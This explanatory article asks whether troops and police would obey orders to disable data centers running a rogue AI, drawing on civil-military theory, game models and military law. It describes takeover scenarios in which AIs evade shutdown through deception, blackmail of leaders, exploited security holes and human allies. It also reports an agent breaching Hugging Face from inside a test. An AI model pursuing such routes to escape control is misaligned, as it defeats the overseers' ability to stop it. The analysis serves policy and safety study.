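# Whether soldiers and police would carry out orders to destroy civilian digital infrastructure

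## The argument that armed humans can always switch an AI off

A common reply to warnings about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is that people could always turn off the computers it runs on, by force if necessary. The warnings mostly concern misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. People who make this argument say that in either case a government could send soldiers or police to the buildings where the AI runs, and they would cut the power or wreck the machines.

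Whether soldiers and police would obey an order to switch off an AI falls under the study of civil-military relations, which covers how political leaders direct armed forces and when those forces comply, resist or take power. No government has yet given them such an order, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from people who were given other orders, such as conscripts told to fire on a crowd or engineers told to blow up their own country's bridges.

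### The steps of the argument

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until computer chips calculate with them. The chips that run the most powerful models need a great deal of electricity and cooling, so companies gather them by the thousand in data centers, which are buildings with their own power and cooling where networked computers run AI models and other services. Somebody with guns controls the ground each data center stands on, so the people with guns can switch the AI off whenever they choose.

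The argument is fairly solid, at least for the largest models, until its last step, which is that armed humans can switch the AI off. A president or prime minister does not personally control any building and must act through a chain of command, the sequence of people through whom an order passes from the political leader to the person who carries it out. That person might be a sergeant with an explosive charge or a police officer beside a circuit breaker. The government can switch the AI off only if the people in this chain obey.

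Soldiers and police ordered to shut down an AI can avoid doing so in several ways. They can refuse openly by telling a superior that they will not carry out the order. They can also drag their feet, appearing to comply while delaying the order or carrying it out badly. Principal-agent theory, which studies how one party gets another to act on its behalf, calls this shirking. Or they can defect from the government that gives the orders, by staying out of the conflict, deserting or joining its opponents. Foot-dragging may be the most dangerous of these against an AI. If a unit reaches a data center six hours late, someone, or the AI itself, could well have copied the weights to another site by then, even though the unit never refused the order.

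Obedience under strain is also a coordination problem, because each soldier's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Officers have good reason to comply if they think the whole army will, but good reason to wait if they expect the neighboring battalion to stay in barracks. Soldiers also have a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality would be obvious to an ordinary soldier, and some will wonder whether an order to blow up a private company's building at home is one.

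Before any of this, somebody has to conclude that an AI is to blame. Attribution, or finding out who or what caused an attack, is already hard when the suspects are human hackers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by RAND, a US research organization, in which players faced this problem while advising on the response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Doubts about the cause would pass down the chain of command with the order, and a persuasive AI might add to them.

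### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, addressed the "unplug the servers" objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He grants that dependence on servers would make it harder for AI systems to disempower people, but he does not find this very reassuring.

His argument starts with the number of AIs there could be. He imagines an AI only about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so by his estimate the developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the copies work together against humanity.

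Karnofsky concedes that if everyone could see what the AIs were doing, people could drastically cut the AIs' numbers by attacking or shutting down the few areas where most of the servers sit. The AIs would therefore first need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. He suggests several ways they could get one. They might recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or honest promises of good treatment later, and the allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names. They might exploit security holes to use a company's server farm for their own ends while everything seemed normal. They might threaten political leaders or chief executives. If AIs were already operating drones and other military equipment, they could defend some territory themselves, or make a deal with a government that would protect it.

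Only the last of these routes stops a soldier who is willing to act. If the fakery is convincing, nobody knows that an order is necessary, so nobody gives one. A blackmailed minister never issues the order. If the AI has human allies, the troops who arrive at the gate find fellow citizens holding a lease, and the task begins to look like an ordinary police action against people who may have broken no law. Karnofsky adds that people would hesitate to attack a headquarters with enough allies and destructive power, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today, while the full scale of the threat "could easily remain ambiguous".

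He calls all this speculative, a set of examples. Much of it depends on AIs coordinating on a huge scale, including the ones that people are using for help, which he stipulates but doesn't defend in the essay. The security holes are less speculative, because AI systems now find and use them. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside an internal test that prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking. The agent got from one company's test into another company's systems, though it was doing a version of what its testers had asked and was far from seeking independence.

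### The case for the optimists

The best case for optimism begins with Karnofsky's concession. Suppose an AI is openly attacking power grids or hospitals, and nobody serious disputes it. Most of the reasons soldiers balk at orders would then be absent. A conscript who cannot bring himself to shoot protesters from his home town would only have to turn off machines that were hurting his neighbors. The coordination problem would also favor the government, since each officer would expect the others to go along.

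The job may also need very few people. A small team with the right technicians can black out a building, whereas holding down a rebellious city takes thousands of soldiers, most of whom must obey at the same time. A government could ask for volunteers and send a second team if the first stalled. On this view, the general mood of the army hardly matters. Infrastructure is also concentrated. To show how few buildings carry the main load, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, cites an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through the data centers of one Virginia county (*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, 2025). That figure is old and describes traffic rather than AI chips, but it suggests that the list of targets might be short.

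Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue against the fatalism that often surrounds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intellect. Such a system would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. For example, a chip can't compute without electricity, however clever its program.

How well small teams solve the problem depends on how many sites must be shut down and why a team might fail. If, for illustration, each team has a 90 percent chance of success and twenty sites must all be shut down, the chance that every team succeeds is about 12 percent (0.9^20), assuming the teams decide independently. Adding an equally reliable reserve team at each site raises that to about 82 percent, but only if the reserves' reasons for failing are unrelated to those of the first teams. A reserve team can easily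 replace one that got lost, but if the first team held back because it did not believe the official story about the AI, the second has probably heard the same doubts.

An AI that could plan would try to avoid the visible emergency that the optimists rely on. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance of winning. Soldiers would be most willing to obey after an open attack had begun, and by then the AI might have other computers to run on.

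### What a government could order

Inside a data center, rows of racks hold the computers, and fiber-optic cables connect them to each other and to the outside world. Cooling equipment carries away the heat. Electricity comes from the grid, usually through a substation, and batteries and diesel generators take over when the grid fails. Many data centers serve many customers at once, so the building that runs an AI model may also store a hospital's records and process a bank's payments.

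A government that wanted to stop the AI could choose among measures that differ widely in force. The main distinction is between disabling a facility, which its owner can later restore, and demolishing it.

| Measure | Who would carry it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halt by the operator | The AI company's own staff | The model stops; staff can restart it |
| Court order, or an agency's order if the law allows one | Company staff, under threat of penalties | The same, if they comply |
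| Power cut enforced by police | Utility workers and site technicians, with police to get them in | Disabled until power returns |
| Seizure | Police or troops, with computer specialists | Disabled, or running under new control |
| Demolition | Military engineers with explosives | Destroyed |
| Airstrike | Air or missile crews, with planners and intelligence staff | Destroyed, perhaps with deaths |

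The mildest measure, stopping a model's output, is by far the fastest. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to *Control Room*, the company's description of the system, it connects every workload on the research infrastructure in which a model produces output. OpenAI designed it to survive failures elsewhere in the infrastructure. If the system itself fails, the models stop producing output.

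The 35 seconds don't include the time somebody takes to decide, which is longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. So an hour might pass before the 35 seconds begin. OpenAI has shown that it will stop its own work even when that delays its research: after the Hugging Face breach it halted many research workloads, and it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

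Troops matter mainly when the operator will not or cannot switch the AI off, because a willing and able operator can do it more easily than they can. Managers might dispute the danger, fear ruin if they stop, or be under threat themselves. The AI might have gained control of the switch, or it might be running on machines the developer does not own because someone stole the weights or the developer published them. In several of these cases, the armed team would lack the help that makes a shutdown easy, and the staff might work against it.

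If an operator chose not to switch an AI off, a government could issue a legal order before resorting to force. In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. *House AI Kill Switch Bill Unveiled*, an article on Lieu's website, lists possible triggers, including an AI's efforts to evade shutdown orders or hide its capabilities, conduct that leads to at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and loss of control.

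At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in committee. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would apply only to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, which would seem to exclude the Hugging Face breach itself. The penalty for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million a day. A fine that large might persuade a company that wants to stay in business, but it would do little to stop one whose managers believed they were days from an unbeatable lead. In that case the government would need to send people to enforce the order in person.

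Every option from cutting the power upward requires people to carry out a physical act, and not all of them are soldiers or police. Disconnecting the building from the grid is not enough, because someone also has to go in and stop the backup generators. Police can secure the site, but they will probably depend on utility workers and technicians, who have sworn no oath and can go home. Seizing the machines preserves them for investigators but also leaves them ready to restart. Demolition removes that risk, but it requires soldiers to do something irreversible in their own country. If the staff are hostile or the building is guarded, an airstrike's one advantage is that it needs no cooperation from anyone at the site.

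### Striking another country's data centers

An order to destroy a building abroad is a different case. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping the peace between AI powers mainly through threats against foreign facilities. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

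Hendrycks and his two coauthors argue that a state racing for AI dominance endangers every other state, whether it loses control of its AI or keeps control and uses it against them. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project. The three think this is relatively easy, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical strikes on data centers. They expect a government that knows this to hold back from an outright bid for dominance, and they believe the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend, among other things, clearly communicated ladders of escalation and putting AI facilities far from population centers.

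Troops are probably more likely to obey an order to strike a foreign target than a domestic one. The order would go to air crews, missile crews or a cyber unit, which are fairly small groups trained to attack foreign targets, and they would know nobody who works in the building. If the site were remote, fewer bystanders would die, which would remove another reason to refuse. But the danger of retaliation would be greater, and officers might hesitate over that. The proposal also depends less on troops obeying than the switch-off argument does, because a deterrent threat succeeds without being carried out if the rival government believes it. Against an AI that has already escaped its developers, troops would have to carry out the strike, and it would have to work.

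### Orders that people obey and that still fail

Switching an AI off by force might not work. Vermeer examined the worst case, a rogue AI that has spread or is about to spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He looked for measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He left out local steps such as cutting the power to particular data centers. After a brief look, he also set aside strikes on power or computing infrastructure because he thought they would be hard to scale up to the whole globe. His doubts therefore do not apply to a single building at a known location.

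The most violent option he considered is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its peak the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per meter, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna. But a single detonation produces fields near that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings also weaken the pulse. One with metal siding and no windows cuts it tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the AI. Unless other nuclear states received a warning and credible signals of intent, the operation would look to them like a first strike.

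Vermeer's second option is to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI could not spread or coordinate. One method is to make the companies that run the internet's backbone withdraw the routing information that directs traffic, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. Another is to take over the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. This looks more manageable because nine of the twelve organizations that operate them have headquarters in the United States. However, stored copies of the servers' data would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

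The remaining option is to disconnect the internet physically. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points, along with key groups of cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. A fuller disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world, plus near-unanimous international agreement, and traffic would still pass through private links and satellites. This is a problem of obedience as well as a technical one, because most of those people would be civilians and many would answer to other governments. Even a complete disconnection would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it was on, and coordinate that work without the internet.

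The third option, which needs hardly any soldiers, is to release other software against the rogue AI. This could be "digital vermin" that multiply and use up the computing power it needs, or a "hunter/killer AI" that finds and deletes it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative, and a program strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control.

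He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that preventing such a crisis matters most. He also argues that planning with partners beforehand would allow fast local, regional and national action in many places, which a lone government cannot improvise. Each of those actions would have its own chain of command and would need utility crews, police officers or soldiers to carry it out.

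## Theories of why soldiers obey and when they stop

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about why soldiers obey civilians who could not force them to. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington attributed it to professionalism. Civilians let officers run military affairs, and in return officers stay out of politics and obey whoever holds legitimate authority. Morris Janowitz, in *The Professional Soldier* (1960), doubted that an army could keep itself so separate. He thought soldiers were becoming more like a police force and would obey because they had absorbed their society's values. On Huntington's theory, an officer ordered to wreck a data center would consider only whether the person giving the order had the authority to give it. Janowitz's theory implies that the officer's view of the order would also reflect public opinion, so if the country were divided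 over whether an AI was dangerous, the army probably would be too.

*Agency Theory*, an article on civil-military relations in Africa, points out that both answers depend on officers submitting voluntarily. The historian Bret Devereaux (2025), in *Collections*, adds that Huntington's argument is circular, because his definition of a professional officer already includes obedience to civilians. German officers had all the training and institutions of a profession, yet they largely escaped civilian oversight before the First World War and later helped one party take over the state. Devereaux describes American practice as a bargain in which the military keeps out of domestic politics, politicians agree not to use it there, and the public trusts it. Officers told to attack a company's building at home might well think the politicians had broken the bargain.

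### Feaver's model of working and shirking

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, made a less flattering assumption in *Armed Servants* (2003), that soldiers have preferences of their own and may act on them if they can get away with it. He borrowed principal-agent theory from economics, where the usual example is an employer (the principal) who can't see everything an employee (the agent) does. In Feaver's version, civilian leaders are the principal and the military is the agent. Soldiers "work" when they try their hardest to do what the civilian leaders want, and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences instead. Shirking in this sense can take a lot of effort, as when a general spends hours on an estimate that exaggerates the cost of an operation to dissuade the president from ordering it.

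The civilians move first, by deciding how closely to monitor the soldiers. At the looser end, they can promote officers they trust and rely on journalists, think tanks and rival services to raise the alarm. For closer monitoring, they can send inspectors or do the planning themselves. Close monitoring catches more shirking, but it takes up the civilians' time and may spoil an operation that the soldiers understand better. Next, the soldiers choose whether to work or shirk. If the civilians discover shirking, they choose whether to punish it. Feaver treated punishment as uncertain because attempts to punish an army have sometimes set off coups, whereas earlier principal-agent models mostly assumed it would happen.

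Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, set out the soldiers' choice as a comparison. Let W be what soldiers gain by working and S what they gain by shirking. Let d be the chance that civilians discover the shirking, p the chance that they then punish it, and C the cost of the punishment to the soldiers. The soldiers work when

W > S − (d × p × C)

Suppose a colonel would gain 8 points by avoiding an order, so that S is 8 more than W. He would lose 20 points if punished, and he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the government would punish him if it caught him. Open refusal is certain to be detected, so his expected loss is 1 × 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. That is more than he would gain, so he will not refuse openly. But if civilians have only a 30 percent chance of recognizing a deliberate delay, his expected loss from delaying is 0.3 × 0.6 × 20 = 3.6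 points, and he will delay because that is less than he would gain.

In Feaver's model, soldiers shirk more as their preferences move away from the civilians' and as discovery or punishment becomes less likely. Feaver assumes that soldiers want honor, as much autonomy as they can get, and policies that do not waste their lives. Honor usually inclines them to obey, so the model includes Huntington's professionalism as one preference among several.

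Feaver tested the model on American history. In the Cold War, civilians and officers disagreed widely, but the officers mostly worked. Owens (2003) explains in *Civilian Rumsfeld* that this was partly because they had seen an unpopular president, Harry Truman, fire a popular general, Douglas MacArthur, and expected punishment if they shirked. In the 1990s, officers expected little punishment from Bill Clinton, whose standing with the military was poor, and they shirked more even though civilians were monitoring them closely. Sulmasy and Yoo mention General Colin Powell, who as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff publicly opposed intervention in Bosnia while civilians were still debating it. This history fits the model, but it is a weak test because it covers only two periods in one country, and they differed in many other ways. It is also hard to predict when civilians will punish officers.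 Bessner and Lorber (2012) re-examined the cases of MacArthur and Powell to work that out in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*.

Feaver limited his claims to established democracies, where soldiers accept that civilians may punish them. *Agency Theory* proposes extending his model to countries with frequent coups, arguing that a coup is just the most extreme form of shirking and that regional bodies such as the African Union can help punish it. In *Right or Wrong?* (2025), Feaver put more weight on norms. He writes that thirty years of American experience show how important norms are and how much strain officers feel under the main one, that civilians have the right to be wrong. Officers who thought an AI was harmless would feel that strain if a president ordered them to destroy it.

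### Applying the model to a data center

A minister could learn within minutes that a data center was still running, because network operators can tell whether it is sending traffic and the power company can tell whether it is drawing electricity from the grid.

A minister could not easily learn why a demolition was delayed. Army engineers know how long it takes to prepare a building for demolition, and civilians mostly have to take their word for it. A commander who disliked the order could report that the charges needed another day, or could send the unit by a slower road. Some South Korean troops dawdled in this way after their president declared martial law in December 2024. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025), a study of officials ordered to suppress protests, describes a similar opportunity for defiance, since the officials may know better than their superiors which protests they cannot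 control. Soldiers sent against an AI would have unusually good excuses. They could say that the gates had locked, that the radios had failed or that a message had called them back, and the AI might really have caused any of these.

How far the soldiers' preferences differed from the president's would depend mostly on what the soldiers believed. A sergeant who thinks the AI is about to kill people wants what the president wants and needs little supervision. Another sergeant may think that the building mainly stores hospital records and that the president has a grudge against the company. Both want to protect the country, so appeals to duty won't resolve their disagreement.

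Punishment would probably help the government least. A court-martial takes months, while the operation might be over in an afternoon. The threat of a trial also deters soldiers only if they expect the same government to be in office when the trial begins, which they might not if an AI were attacking the country or much of the public had turned against the order. Leaders therefore have reason to hide how likely they are to lose power. In the formal model in *Repressive agent defections* (Frugé 2019), they may order repression partly for this purpose, to keep the agents who carry it out from defecting.

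A divided government would make shirking even easier. Sulmasy and Yoo write that an army can resist civilian control by dividing the civilians it answers to, because several overseers have more trouble monitoring it than one would. They cite the political scientist Deborah Avant, who argues that British civilians control their military better than American ones because a parliamentary system merges the executive and the legislature. If a president ordered the demolition of a data center and Congress objected, a colonel who delayed could claim to be obeying Congress.

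Live video from the site would expose some of the false excuses. But in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expect officers who see their autonomy disappearing to bargain more, tacitly, over how many resources the president commits. A commander on camera can't pretend to be placing charges, but can ask for more troops or a written promise of immunity before starting. Such requests may be reasonable, and they could still delay the operation for hours.

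### Singh's account of coups

Feaver's colonel worries mainly about what civilians might do to him, but the officers Naunihal Singh studied worried mainly about one another. Singh, a political scientist then at the US Air War College, tries to explain in *Seizing Power* (2014) why some coups succeed and others fail. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Earlier writers had treated a coup as a battle won by the stronger side, or as an election won by the more popular one.

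For *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh assembled data on every coup attempt he could find from 1950 to 2000 and spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about attempts in Ghana. Most of the officers told him their politics had little to do with the side they took. As Orbach (2017) recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, they chose the side they thought would win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that this helps explain why coups are rarely bloody. Officers do not want to get their soldiers killed for a lost cause or to fire on their own army.

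Coup plotters head for the radio station so that they can broadcast a claim to have already won, Singh says in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*. The claim is usually premature, but it becomes true when unit commanders believe it and back the plotters. A government can use the same method. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos put on his military uniform and denounced a coup on television, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it. During the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but his side persuaded people that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters called off their attack on parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would disobey.

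Orbach thinks Singh leaves out too much. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers steeped in Nazi ideology would not follow the plotters while he lived, and the plot collapsed once it was clear he had survived. When junior officers seized central Tokyo in February 1936, some generals were leaning toward them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a major television station and broadcast from it, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. One of those seven, the attempt of 1967, looks to Rabinowitz more like a case of loyalty than of messaging, because it failed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters.

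These objections weaken the coordination theory less than they weaken Singh's claim that ideology hardly matters. The emperor's command was decisive partly because each officer revered him and partly because each knew that the others did. Shared belief helps soldiers predict what their fellow soldiers will do. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues more broadly that game theory has to start from a country's own experience, because a coup means something different where coups are routine.

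A coup also differs from an order to switch off an AI. In a coup, two groups compete for the army's support, whereas soldiers sent to a data center may have only one commander to follow. Dragu and Lupu model a situation closer to the second in *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*. In their model, once opposition to a regime is strong enough, the leader's agents face a coordination game in which those who expect the others to disobey an order to repress will disobey too. A leader who foresees this becomes less likely to give the order, so a general's doubts about the troops could prevent an AI from being shut down even if no soldier has refused an order.

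Soldiers learn what to expect of each other partly from the past. Little (2017) theorizes in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* that once a regime has survived one challenge, every officer knows it is fairly strong, and they may all hold back from rebelling afterwards, however unhappy they become. No army has a history of shutting down AIs to learn from, though public drills might provide a little of that experience.

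### A game with two units

Suppose one AI runs in two data centers and stops only if both are disabled. Unit A has orders to disable one and unit B the other, and each commander must decide whether to obey before learning what the other has done. The payoffs below are illustrative, and A's is listed first in each pair.

| | B obeys | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys** | 3, 3 | −1, 1 |
| **A refuses** | 1, −1 | 2, 2 |

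If both units obey, the AI stops and they share the credit. If both refuse, the operation collapses, but the government can hardly put everyone on trial. A unit that refuses alone takes the blame for the failure. A unit that obeys alone does worst, because it has destroyed somebody's building without stopping the AI and may have to answer for it in court.

If A expects B to obey, then obeying gives A 3 points and refusing gives 1, so A obeys. If A expects B to refuse, then refusing gives 2 and obeying gives −1, so A refuses. B reasons in the same way. Both obeying is therefore stable, and so is both refusing, since in neither case can one commander do better by switching alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. Both commanders would rather end up with 3 points than 2, but that does not guarantee that they will. (Singh uses a related game, the "battle of the sexes", in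 which the players disagree about which outcome is best but would still rather match than not.)

Each commander's choice depends on how likely the other seems to obey. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will obey. Obeying is then worth 3q − (1 − q) points to A on average, and refusing is worth q + 2(1 − q), so obeying is better only when q is above 0.6. If each commander thinks the other has a 50% chance of obeying, obeying is worth 1 point and refusing 1.5, so both refuse.

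Suppose the president and the head of the army appear together on television, confirm the order and say that the first units are already moving. Each commander sees the broadcast and knows that the other has seen it. If that raises q to 0.8, obeying is worth 2.2 points and refusing 1.2, so both obey. The broadcast creates what game theorists call common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on, but it doesn't change the payoffs. A private message to each commander would do less, since A could not be sure that B had received one. Singh makes a similar point about Twitter, which spreads news quickly but privately.

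A public signal can also lower q. If a respected general announced on the same evening that the army would stay in barracks, q might drop to 0.3, and both units would refuse. The president's broadcast also has the drawback of warning the AI and anyone helping it. A conference call on which every commander could hear the others accept the order would create common knowledge among fewer people, provided the line was secure and the voices were real.

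If the government punished a unit that refused alone, cutting its payoff from 1 to −2, each commander would obey whenever q was above 0.375. Commanders would then obey over a wider range of q, but both refusing would still be stable because the punishment would not apply to units that refused together.

Commanders with strong enough convictions do not face a coordination problem. If both thought the order was criminal, and this took a further 3 points off the value of obeying, each would do better to refuse whatever the other did. If they were so sure of the danger that obeying gained them an extra 4 points, each would obey even if the other refused. Their expectations of each other decide the outcome only between these extremes, where most soldiers would probably be if the evidence against the AI were disputed.

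### Twenty sites

The earlier example of twenty sites gave each team a 90 percent chance of success. Suppose instead that each unit has a 95 percent chance of complying, again independently of the others. This number is illustrative because nobody knows the true one, though it seems generous to the government. The chance that all twenty data centers are shut down is then only 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

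If each site has an equally reliable reserve unit, a site stays on only when both units refuse. That happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time, so the chance of success at all 20 sites rises to 0.9975^20, or about 0.95.

A doubt shared by the whole force could also stop the operation, for example if the army's senior lawyer calls the order illegal or a video convinces everyone that the attack was faked. Reserves would not help, because they would share the doubt. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a doubt stops the operation, the chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

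| Assumption (illustrative) | Chance that all twenty go dark |
|---|---|
| One unit per site | 0.36 |
| One reserve unit per site | 0.95 |
| One reserve per site, 10 percent chance of shared doubt | 0.86 |
| Two reserves per site, 10 percent chance of shared doubt | 0.90 |

Adding reserves cannot raise the government's chance of having the order carried out above 0.90. Halving the chance of shared doubt, from 10 percent to 5, would help slightly more than eliminating every scattered refusal. A government with troops to spare should therefore worry less about a few captains refusing separately than about something that makes them all hesitate at once. It could draw its reserves from another service or from the police, whose members might not share the army's doubts, though they would probably have seen the same news and could react to it in the same way.

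The assumption that refusals are independent is also doubtful. In the two-unit game, a commander who learns that the other has refused will refuse too, so a refusal explained on television could spread, while a captain who quietly fails to turn up is less likely to influence others.

The odds improve if only some of the sites have to be destroyed. Without any reserves, the chance that at least 18 of the 20 units comply is about 92 percent, and the chance that at least 15 do is above 99.9 percent. Scattered refusals then hardly matter, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from doubt shared across units. If a rumor cut each unit's chance of complying to one half, the chance of destroying at least 15 sites would be about 2 percent. Destroying 15 might be enough to slow down an AI that needs thousands of chips working together, but not if a single surviving copy could start again elsewhere.

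A short deadline makes scattered refusals matter again. If no reserve can arrive in time, the chance of getting all twenty sites drops back to 0.36, or 0.32 with the shared doubt included. If each reserve has an even chance of arriving in time, the figures are about 0.59 and 0.53. A unit that stalls past the deadline has the same effect as one that refuses. A longer deadline would let the government send reserves and show the troops its evidence, but it would also allow time for news of the first refusals to reach the other units.

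## What the law tells soldiers and police to do

A legal doubt could easily stop every unit at once, because military lawyers across a force work from the same statutes and manuals. Under these, soldiers in most democracies must presume that an order is lawful and face punishment if they disobey it, but they must refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful.

### Obedience and refusal in American military law

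The Uniform Code of Military Justice is the criminal law of the American armed forces, and the Manual for Courts-Martial contains the president's rules for applying it. Article 90 of the code makes it a crime to willfully disobey a superior commissioned officer's lawful command. The maximum penalty is five years' confinement in peacetime and death in time of war. According to an article on Lawfare, a website about national security law, prosecutors can use Article 90 only if the officer directed the order specifically at the accused. Article 92 covers violations of standing regulations and other lawful orders, and its penalties are mostly lighter.

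Article 92 also covers dereliction of duty, which is the more likely charge for foot-dragging. A captain who openly refuses a colonel's order has largely admitted the Article 90 offense. One who delays risks only the lesser charge, and a prosecutor must prove that the delay was willful or negligent. In Feaver's terms, foot-dragging is less likely to be punished than open refusal, and the punishment is milder. Soldiers who refuse together, intending to override lawful authority, commit mutiny, for which a court-martial can impose death even in peacetime. The heaviest penalty therefore applies to joint refusal, which was the safest way to refuse in the two-unit game.

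Under the manual, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and subordinates disobey it at their own risk. In *U.S. v. Kisala* (2006), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld an order to take the anthrax vaccine and remarked that a professional military could not function unless its members had a duty to obey lawful orders. The same court had earlier upheld the conviction of Michael New, a soldier who refused to wear United Nations insignia on his U.S. Army uniform. New argued that the deployment behind the order, to Macedonia, was illegal. The trial judge treated that as a political question he had no authority to decide, and the appeals court agreed. A soldier who refused to attack a data center on the grounds that the president had misjudged the AI could well lose in the same way.

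The inference of lawfulness does not extend to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, the manual makes obeying orders a defense unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Military courts convicted Lieutenant William Calley under this standard for the 1968 murders of villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam. The judges reasoned that even the most ignorant soldier in the army would have known it was illegal to kill people who could not defend themselves.

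Instructors teach American troops that they have a duty to disobey unlawful orders, but another Lawfare article points out that the code contains no crime of failing to do so. The duty works indirectly. Soldiers who carry out a manifestly unlawful order lose the excuse that they were following orders, and a court can then convict them of whatever crime they committed. The possible outcomes look like this:

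| The order is | A soldier who obeys | A soldier who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Commits no crime | Commits a crime |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Has a defense, unless the soldier knew | Commits no crime, if the judge agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | Is guilty of the underlying crime | Commits no crime |

Soldiers have to choose without being sure whether an order is lawful. If they think it is either lawful or unlawful in some way that isn't obvious, obeying is legally safe either way, while refusing is safe only if the order is unlawful. So the law gives soldiers with honest doubts a reason to obey, and a strong reason to refuse only when the order is plainly illegal.

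### Germany's wider right to refuse

German law gives more protection to soldiers who refuse orders. Under section 11 of the Soldiers Act, they must not follow an order if doing so would be a crime, and they may disregard one that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. As in the United States, soldiers who obey a criminal order are guilty only if they knew it was criminal or this was obvious in the circumstances.

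The larger difference is that German courts have also protected refusal on grounds of conscience. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to keep working on a military software project because he feared that it would support the invasion of Iraq. A lower court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him, holding that the constitution's guarantee of freedom of conscience covered his refusal and that there were serious legal objections to the war. A German engineer who sincerely believed that destroying a data center was wrong might therefore win a case that an American would lose, though the court would closely examine whether the objection was really one of conscience.

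### Whether the illegality would be obvious

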